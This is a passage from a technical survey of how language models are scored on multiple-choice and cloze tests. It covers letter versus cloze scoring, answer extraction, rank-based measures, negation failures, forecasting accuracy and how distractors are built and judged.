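Gu and colleagues test every base model in both formats and report the higher score for each test, since weak models often can't answer by letter. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of their 15 models scored close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze. The same change happens as a single model is trained. OLMo-7B-0424's letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. Later the letter score overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a method for preparing multilingual training data, uses cloze scoring for the same reason.

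Cloze scoring hides progress in strong models. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with lettered options and 69.0% with cloze scoring, so its error rate was about five times as high with cloze.

Scoring smaller models by cloze and larger ones by letters makes sense for each model on its own, but it distorts the differences between them. In Gu and colleagues' results for ARC-Challenge, Llama2-7B scores 54.2% by cloze and Llama2-13B scores 67.3% by letters, a gap of 13 points. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used cloze scoring for both, the gap was 6 points. The two sources differ in other ways too, but the change of format probably explains a good part of the larger gap. A chart of such scores could appear to show a sudden jump in knowledge where models have only learned to use letters.

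Developers have also switched formats without saying so. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent improvement of more than 35 points. Borchmann ran both models in both formats and concluded from the scores that Meta had used cloze scoring for Llama 2 and lettered options for Llama 3. He measured a rise of about 12 points when both models had lettered options (79.6% to 91.3%) and about 7 points when both had cloze scoring (57.4% to 64.2%).

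The format can change which model scores higher. Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Stable LM*, presented a chat model with 1.6 billion parameters that scored 45.5% by cloze on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions in Arabic. It beat every model they compared it with, including some that were eight times its size. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct scored only 30.8%. But when the models were scored by letter, a Qwen2 model of that size beat theirs. They preferred cloze scoring because their own base model had failed to learn to answer by letter during training and because the order of the options can't affect a cloze score. These are good reasons to use cloze scoring to follow a model's training, but weaker reasons to use it to rank that model against others that can answer by letter.

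Publishing both scores avoids most of these problems. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) does this for models compressed to use less memory. It scores each model with three cloze rules and with two lettered lists, one in the original order and one reversed.

### Reading the letter

Evaluations that use lettered options can still disagree about which letter the model chose. A quick method is to compare the probabilities of the four letters as the first token of the reply, but an instruction-tuned model may start with something like "Sure, here is my answer". Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, C has 0.002 and A has 0.001. The program records C, although the model was unlikely to start with a letter and may go on to write that the answer is A.

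*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's first-token choice differs from its written answer, using six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. For the largest Llama 2 model, they differed on 13.2% of questions.

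The two readings can give similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions. For one version of Mistral 7B, they differed on 15.1% of questions, but the scores were 51.2% and 52.0% because the disagreements almost cancelled out. Such disagreements have little effect on a ranking, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to know which questions the model got wrong.

On opinion surveys, the mismatch between the model's first-token choice and its written answer was as high as 66.2%, partly because models refused to answer. On MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject. Asking for a reply that starts with a letter usually helped, but showing a sample answer could skew the first-token choice. When the sample said "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the plain request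 for a letter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that where the first-token choice and the written answer disagree, the written answer is also less sensitive to changes in how the question looks.

Somebody still has to find the answer in the text. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people read 1,000 replies from eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared three automatic methods with the human readings. One was the first-token method. The second searched for set patterns such as "The answer is B". The third was xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, which comes in two sizes. Agreement is measured here by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 when two readers always agree:

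| Method | No set format | Reasoning first | Set format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern search | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (larger version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Between human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The automatic methods did worst when the model reasoned before answering, as reasoning models normally do. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU, pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of those replies, which was enough to hide the benefit of reasoning. With pattern search, the models averaged 57.6% when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they answered in a set format. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%.

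A careless search of a model's reply can also give the model too much credit. *Refiner* (2024) describes a question about temperature where the correct answer was C, 78°F. The model chose B, then explained why each of the other options was unlikely. A program that searched the whole reply for the correct answer found "(C) 78°F" and marked the reply correct.

xFinder has trouble with replies that contradict themselves. In one, the model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded no valid answer, but xFinder accepted a letter. An examiner might reasonably accept the final letter too, so this is partly a question of what the rules are. It is harder to defend accepting a reply that declares several different options correct. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of each kind, and the larger version of xFinder flagged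 only 1.9% of the contradictory ones and 10.9% of those with several answers.

The extractor also sometimes answered the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it replies that deliberately didn't settle on any option. With one such wording, the larger version still returned a letter for 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A model that gives a vague reply can therefore get credit for an answer that the extractor supplied.

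## Measures based on where the right word ranks

A tester who can see a model's probabilities can order every word in its vocabulary from most to least probable. The right word's position in that order is its rank, and several common measures use the rank to score a model. The tester doesn't need to provide a list of options or find an answer letter in the model's reply.

### Six scores for the same model

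Suppose a test has three fill-in-the-blank items, and the right word ranks 1st on one, 3rd on another and 12th on the last. *Precision at k* is the share of items on which the right word is among the top k. The *mean reciprocal rank* has no cut-off. It gives each item 1 divided by the rank of the right word and averages the results:

(1 + 1/3 + 1/12) / 3 ≈ 0.47

A tester can also compare the right word with a fixed set of wrong words and count how many it beats. These are the scores for the three items:

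| Measure | Score | What has no effect on it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | 0.33 | Whether a missed word ranks 2nd or 2,000th |
| Precision at 10 | 0.67 | The order within the top ten, and the order below it |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.47 | Almost everything below the first few places |
| Share of the 20 best-ranked wrong words beaten | 0.78 | Wrong words outside the set |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, distractors all ranked below 12th | 1.00 | Every wrong word that ranks above the distractors |
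| Multiple-choice accuracy, best-ranked wrong word as distractor | 0.33 | How far the right word falls behind |

The last two rows show the same model answering the same stems by cloze scoring. The model always picks the right word when every distractor ranks below 12th. When the distractor is the wrong word it ranks highest, it picks the right word only if that word ranks 1st, so accuracy equals precision at 1.

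Distractors picked at random are nearly as easy as the weak ones in the table. If a tester draws three from a vocabulary of 21,000 words, a right word that ranks 12th will rank above all three about 99.8% of the time. A right word that ranks 1,000th will do so about 86% of the time, although the model would hardly ever write it.

None of these measures depends on how close the contest was. A right word with a probability of 0.90 and a right word that wins by 0.31 to 0.30 both rank 1st. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, does take the margin into account. The tester rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to 1, then adds up the squared errors:

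Brier score = (1 − p_key)² + the sum of p² over the distractors

The Brier score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2. In the heat, light and sound question, the key, "energy", had a probability of 0.40 and the four options together had 0.472, so the rescaled value for "energy" is 0.85 and the Brier score is about 0.04. Because of the rescaling, the score would be the same if all four options were a thousand times less probable.

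### Facts as blanks to fill

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used precision at k to measure how many facts a model had learned from its training text. Their test, LAMA, turns a fact such as (Dante, born in, Florence) into a sentence with a blank at the end. The main model they tested was BERT, a masked language model from Google.

The rank of a word depends on how many words are being ranked. Petroni and colleagues tested one model with a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens and another, BERT, with about 30,000, so they ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared. They also left out every fact whose answer took more than one token.

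The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database. It ranked the right word in the top ten for about 60% of them and in the top 100 for about 80%. The choice of k can also change how two systems compare. On 305 rewritten quiz questions, BERT's precision at 1 was 17.4%, compared with 37.5% for DrQA, a system that looks up answers in Wikipedia. At k = 10, the scores were 57.1% and 63.5%, which narrowed the gap from about 20 points to about 6.

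Some of BERT's right answers may be good guesses. Petroni and colleagues tested a baseline that always gives the most frequent answers for each type of fact, whatever the subject. It scores 22.0% on the Wikidata facts overall. Where each subject has one answer and each answer one subject, as with capital cities, the baseline scores only 1.8% and BERT scores 74.5%, which is good evidence that BERT has stored those facts. Where subjects can have several answers and answers several subjects, the baseline scores 22.0% and BERT 24.3%, which is hardly any evidence that BERT has stored them.

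Ranking measures also penalized reasonable answers. For "Time is ___", the expected word was "finite", and BERT's first three guesses were "short", "passing" and "precious". For the English bulldog, BERT ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third. Petroni and colleagues removed other valid answers from the ranking, but only those in their data. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) raises this objection, noting that birds have both legs and eyes.

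Petroni and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge, since a different wording of the sentence might have worked better. That seems right for facts the model can retrieve, but lucky guesses inflate the score. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, applied a similar top-k measure to newer models and found that the right answer was often among the most probable candidates even when the model's output was wrong or expressed uncertainty.

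### A bird, and not a bird

A model can rank the right word highly without making full use of the sentence. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on sentences that psychologists wrote for experiments on people. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing that ___. The right word is "lipstick", and the two wrong ones are "mascara" and "bracelet".

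On 34 passages like this, how good the larger BERT seemed at common sense depended on the measure. It ranked the right word first 35.3% of the time and in the top five 52.9%. It gave the right word a higher probability than both wrong ones in 79.4% of cases, but this fell to 58.8% when Ettinger required a lead of more than 0.01 in probability.

Another set of sentences, such as "A robin is a ___", tested categories. The right category was always in BERT's top five words, but it came first less than half the time. In the other cases, BERT's first choice repeated the noun, which still made a true sentence ("A daisy is a daisy").

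Ettinger then added "not" to the sentences. In every case, BERT gave a higher probability to the word that made the sentence false. For example, it ranked "bird" above "tree" in "A robin is not a ___".

This striking result comes from a strange test. Hardly anybody would finish "A robin is not a ___" with "tree", and BERT had learned to predict words rather than judge whether sentences are true. On a few sentences that were more natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger BERT always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. Ettinger suspects that such sentences are more common in the training text, so this success doesn't prove that BERT understood negation.

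Newer models still have trouble with "not", though the result depends on the measure. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without, and compared the scores of two candidate words. The right word scored higher in 92% to 97% of cases without the negation, but in only 45% to 58% of cases with it, which is close to chance.

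But Zhou and colleagues also found that adding the negation shifted the relative probability of the two words in the right direction 95% to 98% of the time. For example, "bird" might be 100 times as probable as the alternative in a sentence about animals that can fly, but only three times as probable in one about animals that cannot. The model has reacted to "cannot", but "bird" still ranks first, so the item counts as wrong. Switching off some of the models' later attention components, which carry information between words, raised accuracy on the negated prompts by 8 to 21 points at the best setting for each model. So in at least some of the failures, the model responded correctly to the negation, but too weakly to change which word ranked first.

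The problem also appears when models write their own answers, not just when their probabilities are compared. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions that the models had answered correctly without the "not", they repeated the same answer 37% to 71% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. Repetition was more common when the model was more confident in the original answer. A model might take such an odd question for a typing error, but this seems unlikely to explain all of the repetition.

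### Ranking against plausible wrong answers

LAMA ranks the right word against thousands of others, many of which aren't answers at all. *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors* (Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can continue "The capital of France is" with "a city of contrasts", which is good English but doesn't show whether the model knows the capital. "Germany shares a border with" has several right answers, so a model that writes "Poland" may or may not know that "Switzerland" is also right. Measuring the probability of the right answer avoids some of these problems, but someone has to decide how high it must be to count as knowledge. The probability is also hard to compare between models, since a model trained on quizzes is more likely to answer a question with a name.

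Their solution is to compare the right answer only with distractors. For a cloze sentence c and a possible answer o, they add up the probabilities of all the names that Wikidata lists for o, each followed by the end of the sentence:

Pl(o | c) = the sum of P(name, end of sentence | c) over all names of o

This reduces the competition between different wordings of one answer, and it works for names of any length. The model gets a point for each distractor with a lower total than the right answer. *Avg@n* is the share of the n distractors with a lower total than the right answer, and *Min@n* is 1 if all of them have a lower total and 0 otherwise. Both can be averaged over several wordings of the cloze sentence.

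A distractor must be the same type of thing as the right answer, such as a city. It mustn't share a name with the right answer, and Wikidata mustn't list it as true. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tried several ways to find distractors:

- They drew things of the right type at random.
- They picked those that had the most distinctive properties in common with the right answer.
- They put former right answers first, such as past US presidents, and then added similar ones.
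- They searched for the wrong answers that the model itself found most probable, allowing only names of valid distractors.

The last method produced by far the hardest distractors. On 1,000 facts, the first distractor it found beat the right answer about 60% of the time for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. With up to 100 distractors, the average Min@n dropped slightly further and settled at about 0.35. This further drop comes from cases where the first search missed the model's highest-scoring wrong answer. If the search had always found that answer first, the other 99 distractors would have made no difference, because a right answer that beats the highest-scoring wrong answer also beats the rest.

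Answers that used to be correct are also hard to reject, because the training text contains many outdated statements. They lowered Min@1 by 0.17 compared with similar answers alone, but only on a special set of facts that had changed. Only about 1% of all the facts had a former answer to use.

To see whether the measure agrees with human judgement, Ammar Khodja and colleagues used 210 facts on which people had questioned GPT-2 XL and rated its replies. Agreement here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They also took 32 badly worded cloze sentences, corrected them, and compared the scores before and after:

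| Measure | Agreement with people | Agreement before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | 0.185 | – |
| Random distractors | 0.225 | – |
| Similar and former answers | 0.242 | – |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.262 | 0.63 |
| The model's favourite wrong answers | 0.282 | 0.92 |
| A language model as judge | 0.293 | 0.58 |

The first column is weak evidence for distractors because all the values are low and the lead of 0.02 over plain probability is smaller than the variation between different parts of the data. The people who rated the replies also didn't agree very well. The second column is stronger evidence. A clumsy phrase such as "is located in the Japan" probably makes all country names less likely, so it changes the probability of "Japan" more than the order of the names.

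If the distractors are the wrong answers each model rates most likely, every model gets a different test, and a model that rates one wrong answer as very likely gets a harder one. Similar and former answers are the same for every model, which makes the scores easier to compare. But they needed about 110 distractors to reach their best agreement with people, while the models' own top wrong answers came close with about 15.

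In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge in almost the same way, as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. They, too, warn that random wrong answers are often too easy, so they had the model answer each question 1,000 times and used those answers. In their example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The right answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW is a plausible wrong answer because it makes an engine called the B58.

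The question had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs by raw probability and in two by average probability per token. It ranked five pairs correctly when the score was the probability of "True" after a request to check the answer. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked all eight correctly. If the only answers had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have given the same result, and the test would not have shown these differences.

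### Why accuracy is hard to forecast

Developers want to predict how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. They can use smaller models to predict its average log-likelihood on ordinary text fairly well, but its accuracy on particular tests has been much harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced much of this difficulty to the wrong options.

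One study tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests, using cloze-style probabilities. For each question, it measured how closely the result tracked training computation at each step of the calculation, from the log-likelihood of the correct answer to the final mark. On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total for all the options, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

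Accuracy also depends on how the probability not given to the key is divided among the distractors. Suppose the key has a probability of 0.4 and there are three distractors. The model is right if each distractor has 0.2, but wrong if one has 0.6 and the others have 0. To forecast accuracy, a developer therefore has to know how the probability of each distractor will change, as well as that of the key.

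The Brier score changes smoothly, but it doesn't solve this. In the example it is 0.48 when the distractors share the remaining probability equally and 0.72 when one distractor has all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score was about as hard to predict as the key's share of the options' total probability. They also found that keys and distractors tend to become more probable together as models grow, but that for any given probability of the key, the probability of the distractors could vary by several orders of magnitude.

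Distractors still affect accuracy when it is averaged over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the model gets an item right if one of them was close to the key in probability, but has no effect if neither was. Average accuracy therefore can't be calculated from the average probability of the key, though it may still change smoothly as models grow.

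### Replacing accuracy with something smoother

One way to keep the distractors from affecting the score is to score only the right answer. In *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), *bits per byte* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the right answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If the right answer is "energy" and the model gives it a probability of 0.40, that is 1.32 bits over six bytes, or 0.22 bits per byte. Lower values are better.

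*Signal and Noise* (2025) compared bits per byte with the usual scores on 30 tests. On almost all of them, differences between models stood out more clearly from the random ups and downs of training when measured in bits per byte. This measure also gave smaller errors when researchers used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 13 billion, and it made 150-million-parameter models a better guide to how 1-billion-parameter models would rank.

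That makes it good for choosing between training recipes. But it is an incomplete measure of knowledge, because the right answer can become more probable while a wrong one remains more probable still. A model might also improve its score just by learning the style of the test's answers.

Accuracy may be more predictable than its reputation suggests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a simple curve to accuracy Q and training computation C:

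−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first corrected accuracy for chance, using the average score of ten tiny models as the chance level. They then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by about 2 points on average over twelve tests, some of which weren't multiple choice.

Many earlier forecasts had two stages, first predicting the log-likelihood of the right answer and then converting it to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues found that this approach often fitted the existing models better but predicted the larger ones worse. In their main comparison, the average relative error was over 6% for the two-stage methods and about 2% for predicting accuracy directly. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

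These results are compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. Results on single questions can be erratic while the total over a thousand questions follows a smooth curve. A curve fitted directly to accuracy already includes the effect of that test's distractors, so replacing them would require fitting a new curve. Krajewski and colleagues left out results less than 5 points above chance when fitting the curve, and they warn that forecasts become unreliable below an amount of computation that differs from test to test.

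*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) forecasts accuracy much further ahead, from 80,000 training steps to 1.4 million. It found that measures based on expert solutions to the task predicted accuracy better than computation or log-likelihood on general web text did. This makes sense, since a model can get better at predicting web pages without getting equally better at a particular exam.

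A smooth measure can also change how large the difference between two good models looks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers a task that succeeds only if all T steps go right. If the loss per step is L, accuracy is e^(−LT), and the error rate is roughly LT when LT is small. With 20 steps, a model with a loss of 0.001 scores 98.0% and one with a loss of 0.0001 scores 99.8%. The paper argues that the right scale depends on what the user cares about. For a single task, the two models are almost equally good, but over a million tasks the first fails about 20,000 times and the second about 2,000.

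## What makes a wrong option work

Test writers worked on distractors long before language models existed, and they broadly agree that a good one tempts people who don't know the answer but is still wrong. In *Pedagogically Aligned Objectives Create Reliable Automatic Cloze Tests*, Ondov, Demner-Fushman and Attal (2024) turned this advice into formulas that a program can use to pick distractors for any passage.

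### Plausible, incorrect and distinct

Their program writes reading tests for people, and it looks for words with three properties:

- A plausible word fits the sentence that contains the blank.
- An incorrect word doesn't fit the passage as a whole.
- A distinct word doesn't mean nearly the same as the key or another distractor. If two options are synonyms, a test-taker can cross out both, because only one option can be right.

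A masked language model supplies the numbers for the first two. It computes the probability of each candidate word w twice, once from the sentence alone and once from the whole passage, and the program looks for a large difference:

ln P(w | sentence) − ln P(w | passage)

One of their passages is about checking travellers for disease. An official wants to find out "if they were ___ when they arrive", and the missing word is "exposed". From the sentence alone, "they" could be parcels:

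| Word | Sentence only | Whole passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | −2.48 | −12.33 | 9.85 |
| contaminated | −3.88 | −6.07 | 2.19 |
| contagious | −8.57 | −1.89 | −6.69 |

"Damaged" is about 19,000 times as probable without the passage as with it. That makes it a good distractor, since anyone who has understood that "they" are people will reject it. "Contaminated" also fits the sentence, but it makes sense in the passage too, so it would be unfair to mark it wrong. (The formula printed in the paper adds the two logarithms, which would reward words that fit the passage. The paper's explanation and its word list use the difference.)

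To measure distinctiveness, the program gives each pair of options a dissimilarity between 0 and 1 and takes the harmonic mean, which is low if even one pair is too similar. If five of the six pairs among four options have a dissimilarity of 0.9 and the sixth has 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.77 but the harmonic mean is only 0.39. The program then swaps words until it finds a good combination. In a passage about researchers who put 29 dogs in a room with a yawning man, it replaced "dogs" with a blank and offered "women", "teens" and "journalists" as distractors. It avoided "chimpanzees", which could be taken as a right answer, and didn't use "teenagers" alongside "teens".

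Ondov and colleagues recruited 200 people online, each of whom took a computer-made test and one written by teachers. Scores on tests from the new program correlated at 0.63 with scores on the teachers' tests, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier system. The two halves of each test also agreed better with each other (0.67 against 0.57). When the program also chose which words to remove, the tests became more consistent, with agreement between the halves rising to 0.76, but less valid, as their correlation with the teachers' tests fell to 0.52, the lowest of the four systems.

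The three formulas may not capture what makes a distractor good. Ondov and colleagues used the teachers' own questions to check whether distractors that scored higher on each formula better separated strong readers from weak ones. The correlations were 0.15 for distinctiveness, 0.09 for incorrectness and −0.08 for plausibility. All three are very small, and the last has the wrong sign, perhaps because the most plausible distractors mislead good readers too.

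### The five per cent rule

With human test-takers, a more direct way to find out whether a distractor works is to count the people who choose it. In *Functional Distractors*, Haladyna and Downing (1988) also consider who those people are, describing a functional distractor as a plausible wrong answer that attracts people with low scores on the whole test more than people with high ones. A common rule of thumb also requires at least 5% of test-takers to choose it.

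Raymond, Stevens and Bucak (2018), in *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, point out that this rule is unfair to easy questions. If 82% of people answer correctly and the rest divide equally among four distractors, each distractor gets 4.5% and fails. They suggest a threshold that depends on the share of people who choose the key, p:

threshold = 0.1 × (1 − p)

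In other words, a distractor works if it attracts at least a tenth of the people who got the question wrong. They tried both rules on 840 five-option questions from an exam for doctors, with about 1,200 people taking each version. This is the share of questions with each number of working distractors:

| Working distractors | 5% rule | Sliding threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 34.4% |
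| 2 | 34.9% | 38.8% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 13.1% |
| 0 | 11.5% | 0.7% |

Even by the kinder rule, and in a professionally written exam, only about one question in eight had four distractors that worked.

This is why many researchers recommend fewer options. In 2005 Michael Rodriguez combined 80 years of studies and concluded that three were enough. Rodriguez (2014) recalls in *Distractor functioning in modified items* that cutting the number from four or five to three had little or no average effect on difficulty or reliability. The original study's reason, quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), is that extra options are typically implausible. When Raymond and colleagues simulated dropping the least popular distractor from every question on their exam, the reliability of the scores fell from 0.884 to 0.880. Dropping two lowered it to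 0.867. They lean towards four options because the third distractor still attracted some of the weaker candidates.

The advice doesn't carry over directly to language models. Part of the case for three options is that people read slowly and have limited time, which matters much less for a program. The 5% rule also needs many test takers. A tester may have ten models rather than 1,200 doctors, and a model that always takes its most probable option chooses each distractor either always or never.

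One substitute is to look at the probabilities of the options the model didn't choose. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, rescale these to add up to 1 and measure how evenly they are spread. The result is 1 if the remaining options are equally probable and 0 if one of them has all the probability. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the values for single questions had almost no correlation, so the spread for one model was usually little help in predicting the spread for another on the same question. Song and Park use the measure only to describe whole tests. A distractor probably has to be judged for a particular model or group of models, just as it has to be judged for a particular group of pupils.

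### What each kind of mistake reveals

Readers can choose two distractors equally often even though the distractors test different things. *Developing, evaluating, and refining an automatic generator of diagnostic multiple choice cloze* (Mostow, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DQGen, a program built around this idea. DQGen removes the last word of a paragraph in a children's text and adds three distractors, each designed to detect a different kind of reading problem. For example, a paragraph about cells that patrol the body, eat germs and make antibodies ends "That helps your body find and kill ___."

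| Option | Type | What a child who picks it has missed |
|---|---|---|
| are | Ungrammatical | The grammar of the sentence |
| intestines | Nonsensical | The meaning of the sentence |
| terrorists | Locally plausible | The link to earlier sentences |
| germs | Key | |

To find an ungrammatical distractor, DQGen takes a word from the paragraph that is a different part of speech from the key. The other two distractors must be the same part of speech as the key. DQGen then checks whether the phrases they form occur in a huge collection compiled by Google. "Find and kill terrorists" occurs there, so it counts as plausible, but "find and kill intestines" doesn't. A plausible distractor must also be unrelated to the topic of the earlier sentences, because otherwise it might be a correct answer.

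If all three distractors were like "are", a child could get full marks by knowing some grammar. A child who understands each sentence but doesn't connect them will reject "are" and "intestines" but be as likely to pick "terrorists" as "germs". Only the third distractor, "terrorists", reveals this problem.

In a trial with 24 children, 130 of 200 answers were correct. The children chose the plausible distractor 27 times, the nonsensical one 22 times and the ungrammatical one 14 times. The other seven responses were null. The design predicts this order, though 27 and 22 are close.

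Plausible distractors are the hardest to make. When eight people sorted the options from an early version of the program DQGen, they agreed with the intended type for 91% of the ungrammatical distractors, 63% of the nonsensical ones and only 32% of the plausible ones. In one failed question, children "made two years of progress in only eight ___". DQGen offered "tutors", "cauliflower" and "cities", so a reader can choose "months" without reading the rest of the paragraph. Huang and Mostow (2015) compared a later version with human writers in *Evaluating Human and Automated Generation of Distractors for Diagnostic Multiple-Choice Cloze Questions*. The program was better at ungrammatical distractors and slightly better at nonsensical ones, but people were better at plausible ones.

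The same reasoning suggests recording which wrong options a language model chooses. Two models with the same 65% accuracy may have quite different weaknesses if one tends to choose "terrorists" and the other "intestines".

### Where the wrong answers come from

Tests of language models often have thousands of questions, so few builders can plan every distractor as carefully as DQGen's. Builders have drawn wrong answers from at least four sources, and each makes a different kind of mistake more likely.

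Teachers are the traditional source of wrong options. *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2017) introduced CLOTH, a set of 99,433 fill-in-the-blank questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. Teachers chose both the blanks and the wrong options. In one story, Nancy gets to the office on her first day, finds nobody there and thinks "I am the ___ to arrive." The options are "last", "second", "third" and "first". All four fit the sentence, so the child has to remember that the office was empty to choose "first".

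A language model of the time scored 69.5% on CLOTH when it saw one sentence and 70.7% when it saw three, while people who read the whole passage scored 85.9%. Xie and colleagues report that people who saw only one sentence did about as well as the model, which suggests that the model had difficulty mainly with longer passages. But only about 22% of the questions in a sample of 3,000 needed information from outside the sentence, and 26.5% tested grammar, such as tenses and prepositions. Teachers write distractors for the mistakes they expect from their pupils, so a preposition question that is hard for someone learning English as a foreign language may be easy for a model trained on billions of English sentences.

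Adversarial filtering selects wrong options that exploit a model's weaknesses. Rowan Zellers and colleagues used it to build two passage-continuation tests, SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019). A language model writes many wrong endings, and the builders train a second model to tell them from the real one. They replace the endings that the second model detects easily and repeat the process until that model does badly. People then check the results.

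The surviving endings are those that a particular model misclassified, so the test is harder for that model and similar ones than for a model with different weaknesses. SWAG became much easier within months, when BERT came out, and HellaSwag used BERT as its filter. The filter also can't remove clues it doesn't detect, and later models can use them. The small models that Song and Park tested scored 58% on HellaSwag even with the passage hidden. The filter will also keep supposedly wrong endings that are actually acceptable, and only the human check can catch them.

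A third source of distractors is the wrong answers that models give when they have no options to choose from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, ran 60 open models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and used their wrong answers as distractors in a multiple-choice version called GSM-MC. Suppose a question says that Natalia sells four clips in April and half as many in May, and asks how many she sells altogether. The correct answer is 6, and the distractors are 4, 2 and 8. A model that calculates only the May sales will find its answer, 2, among the options.

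To see whether such distractors are worth the trouble, they also made a version with random numbers, usually between half and one and a half times the right answer. They built ten sets of questions of each kind and compared models' scores with their scores on the original, open problems:

| Distractors | Typical variation between sets | Correlation with open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Models' wrong answers | 1.08 points | 0.86 |
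| Random numbers | 1.02 points | 0.71 |

Redrawing distractors of the same kind hardly changed a model's score, but the kind of distractor clearly affected which models scored well. One likely reason is that random numbers don't include the answer a common mistake produces, so a model that makes the mistake has to choose again and may pick the key. Random numbers from a range centred on the key also partly give the key away. With three of them, the key is the second-smallest option 37.5% of the time, so always picking that option beats the 25% expected from guessing.

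GSM-MC's distractors are wrong answers given by models, so they depend on which models took part. Even good models get difficult problems wrong, but the only distractors for an easy problem may be the strange answers of the weakest models. Converting the problems to multiple choice also changes the task, because the model has to give a letter without writing out any working. This cut the time to test one model from seven hours to 13 minutes, but the best of the 60 models, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored only 61.1%.

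Finally, a model can write distractors on request. MMLU-Pro (2024) took many of its questions from MMLU, used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the results. The extra options make lucky guesses less likely, but a model tends to write distractors that it can recognize as wrong, and similar models may recognize them too. Many of the nine distractors can also be padding, as Rodriguez warned about human tests. If a model can easily rule out six of them, it only has to guess among four options, as it would have before the expansion.

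### From one distractor to four

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, measured what each extra distractor does to a model's score. They took 1,200 questions from MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam, and kept the stem and key of each. They then drew one, two, three or four distractors at random from the question's own list. The models had to answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. These are the results in per cent for two of the 17 models, with the scores corrected for chance alongside:

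| Distractors | Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected | GPT-5.2 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3 | 55 | 95.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 68.3 | 52 | 93.2 | 90 |
| 3 | 62.1 | 49 | 92.2 | 90 |
| 4 | 56.8 | 46 | 90.5 | 88 |
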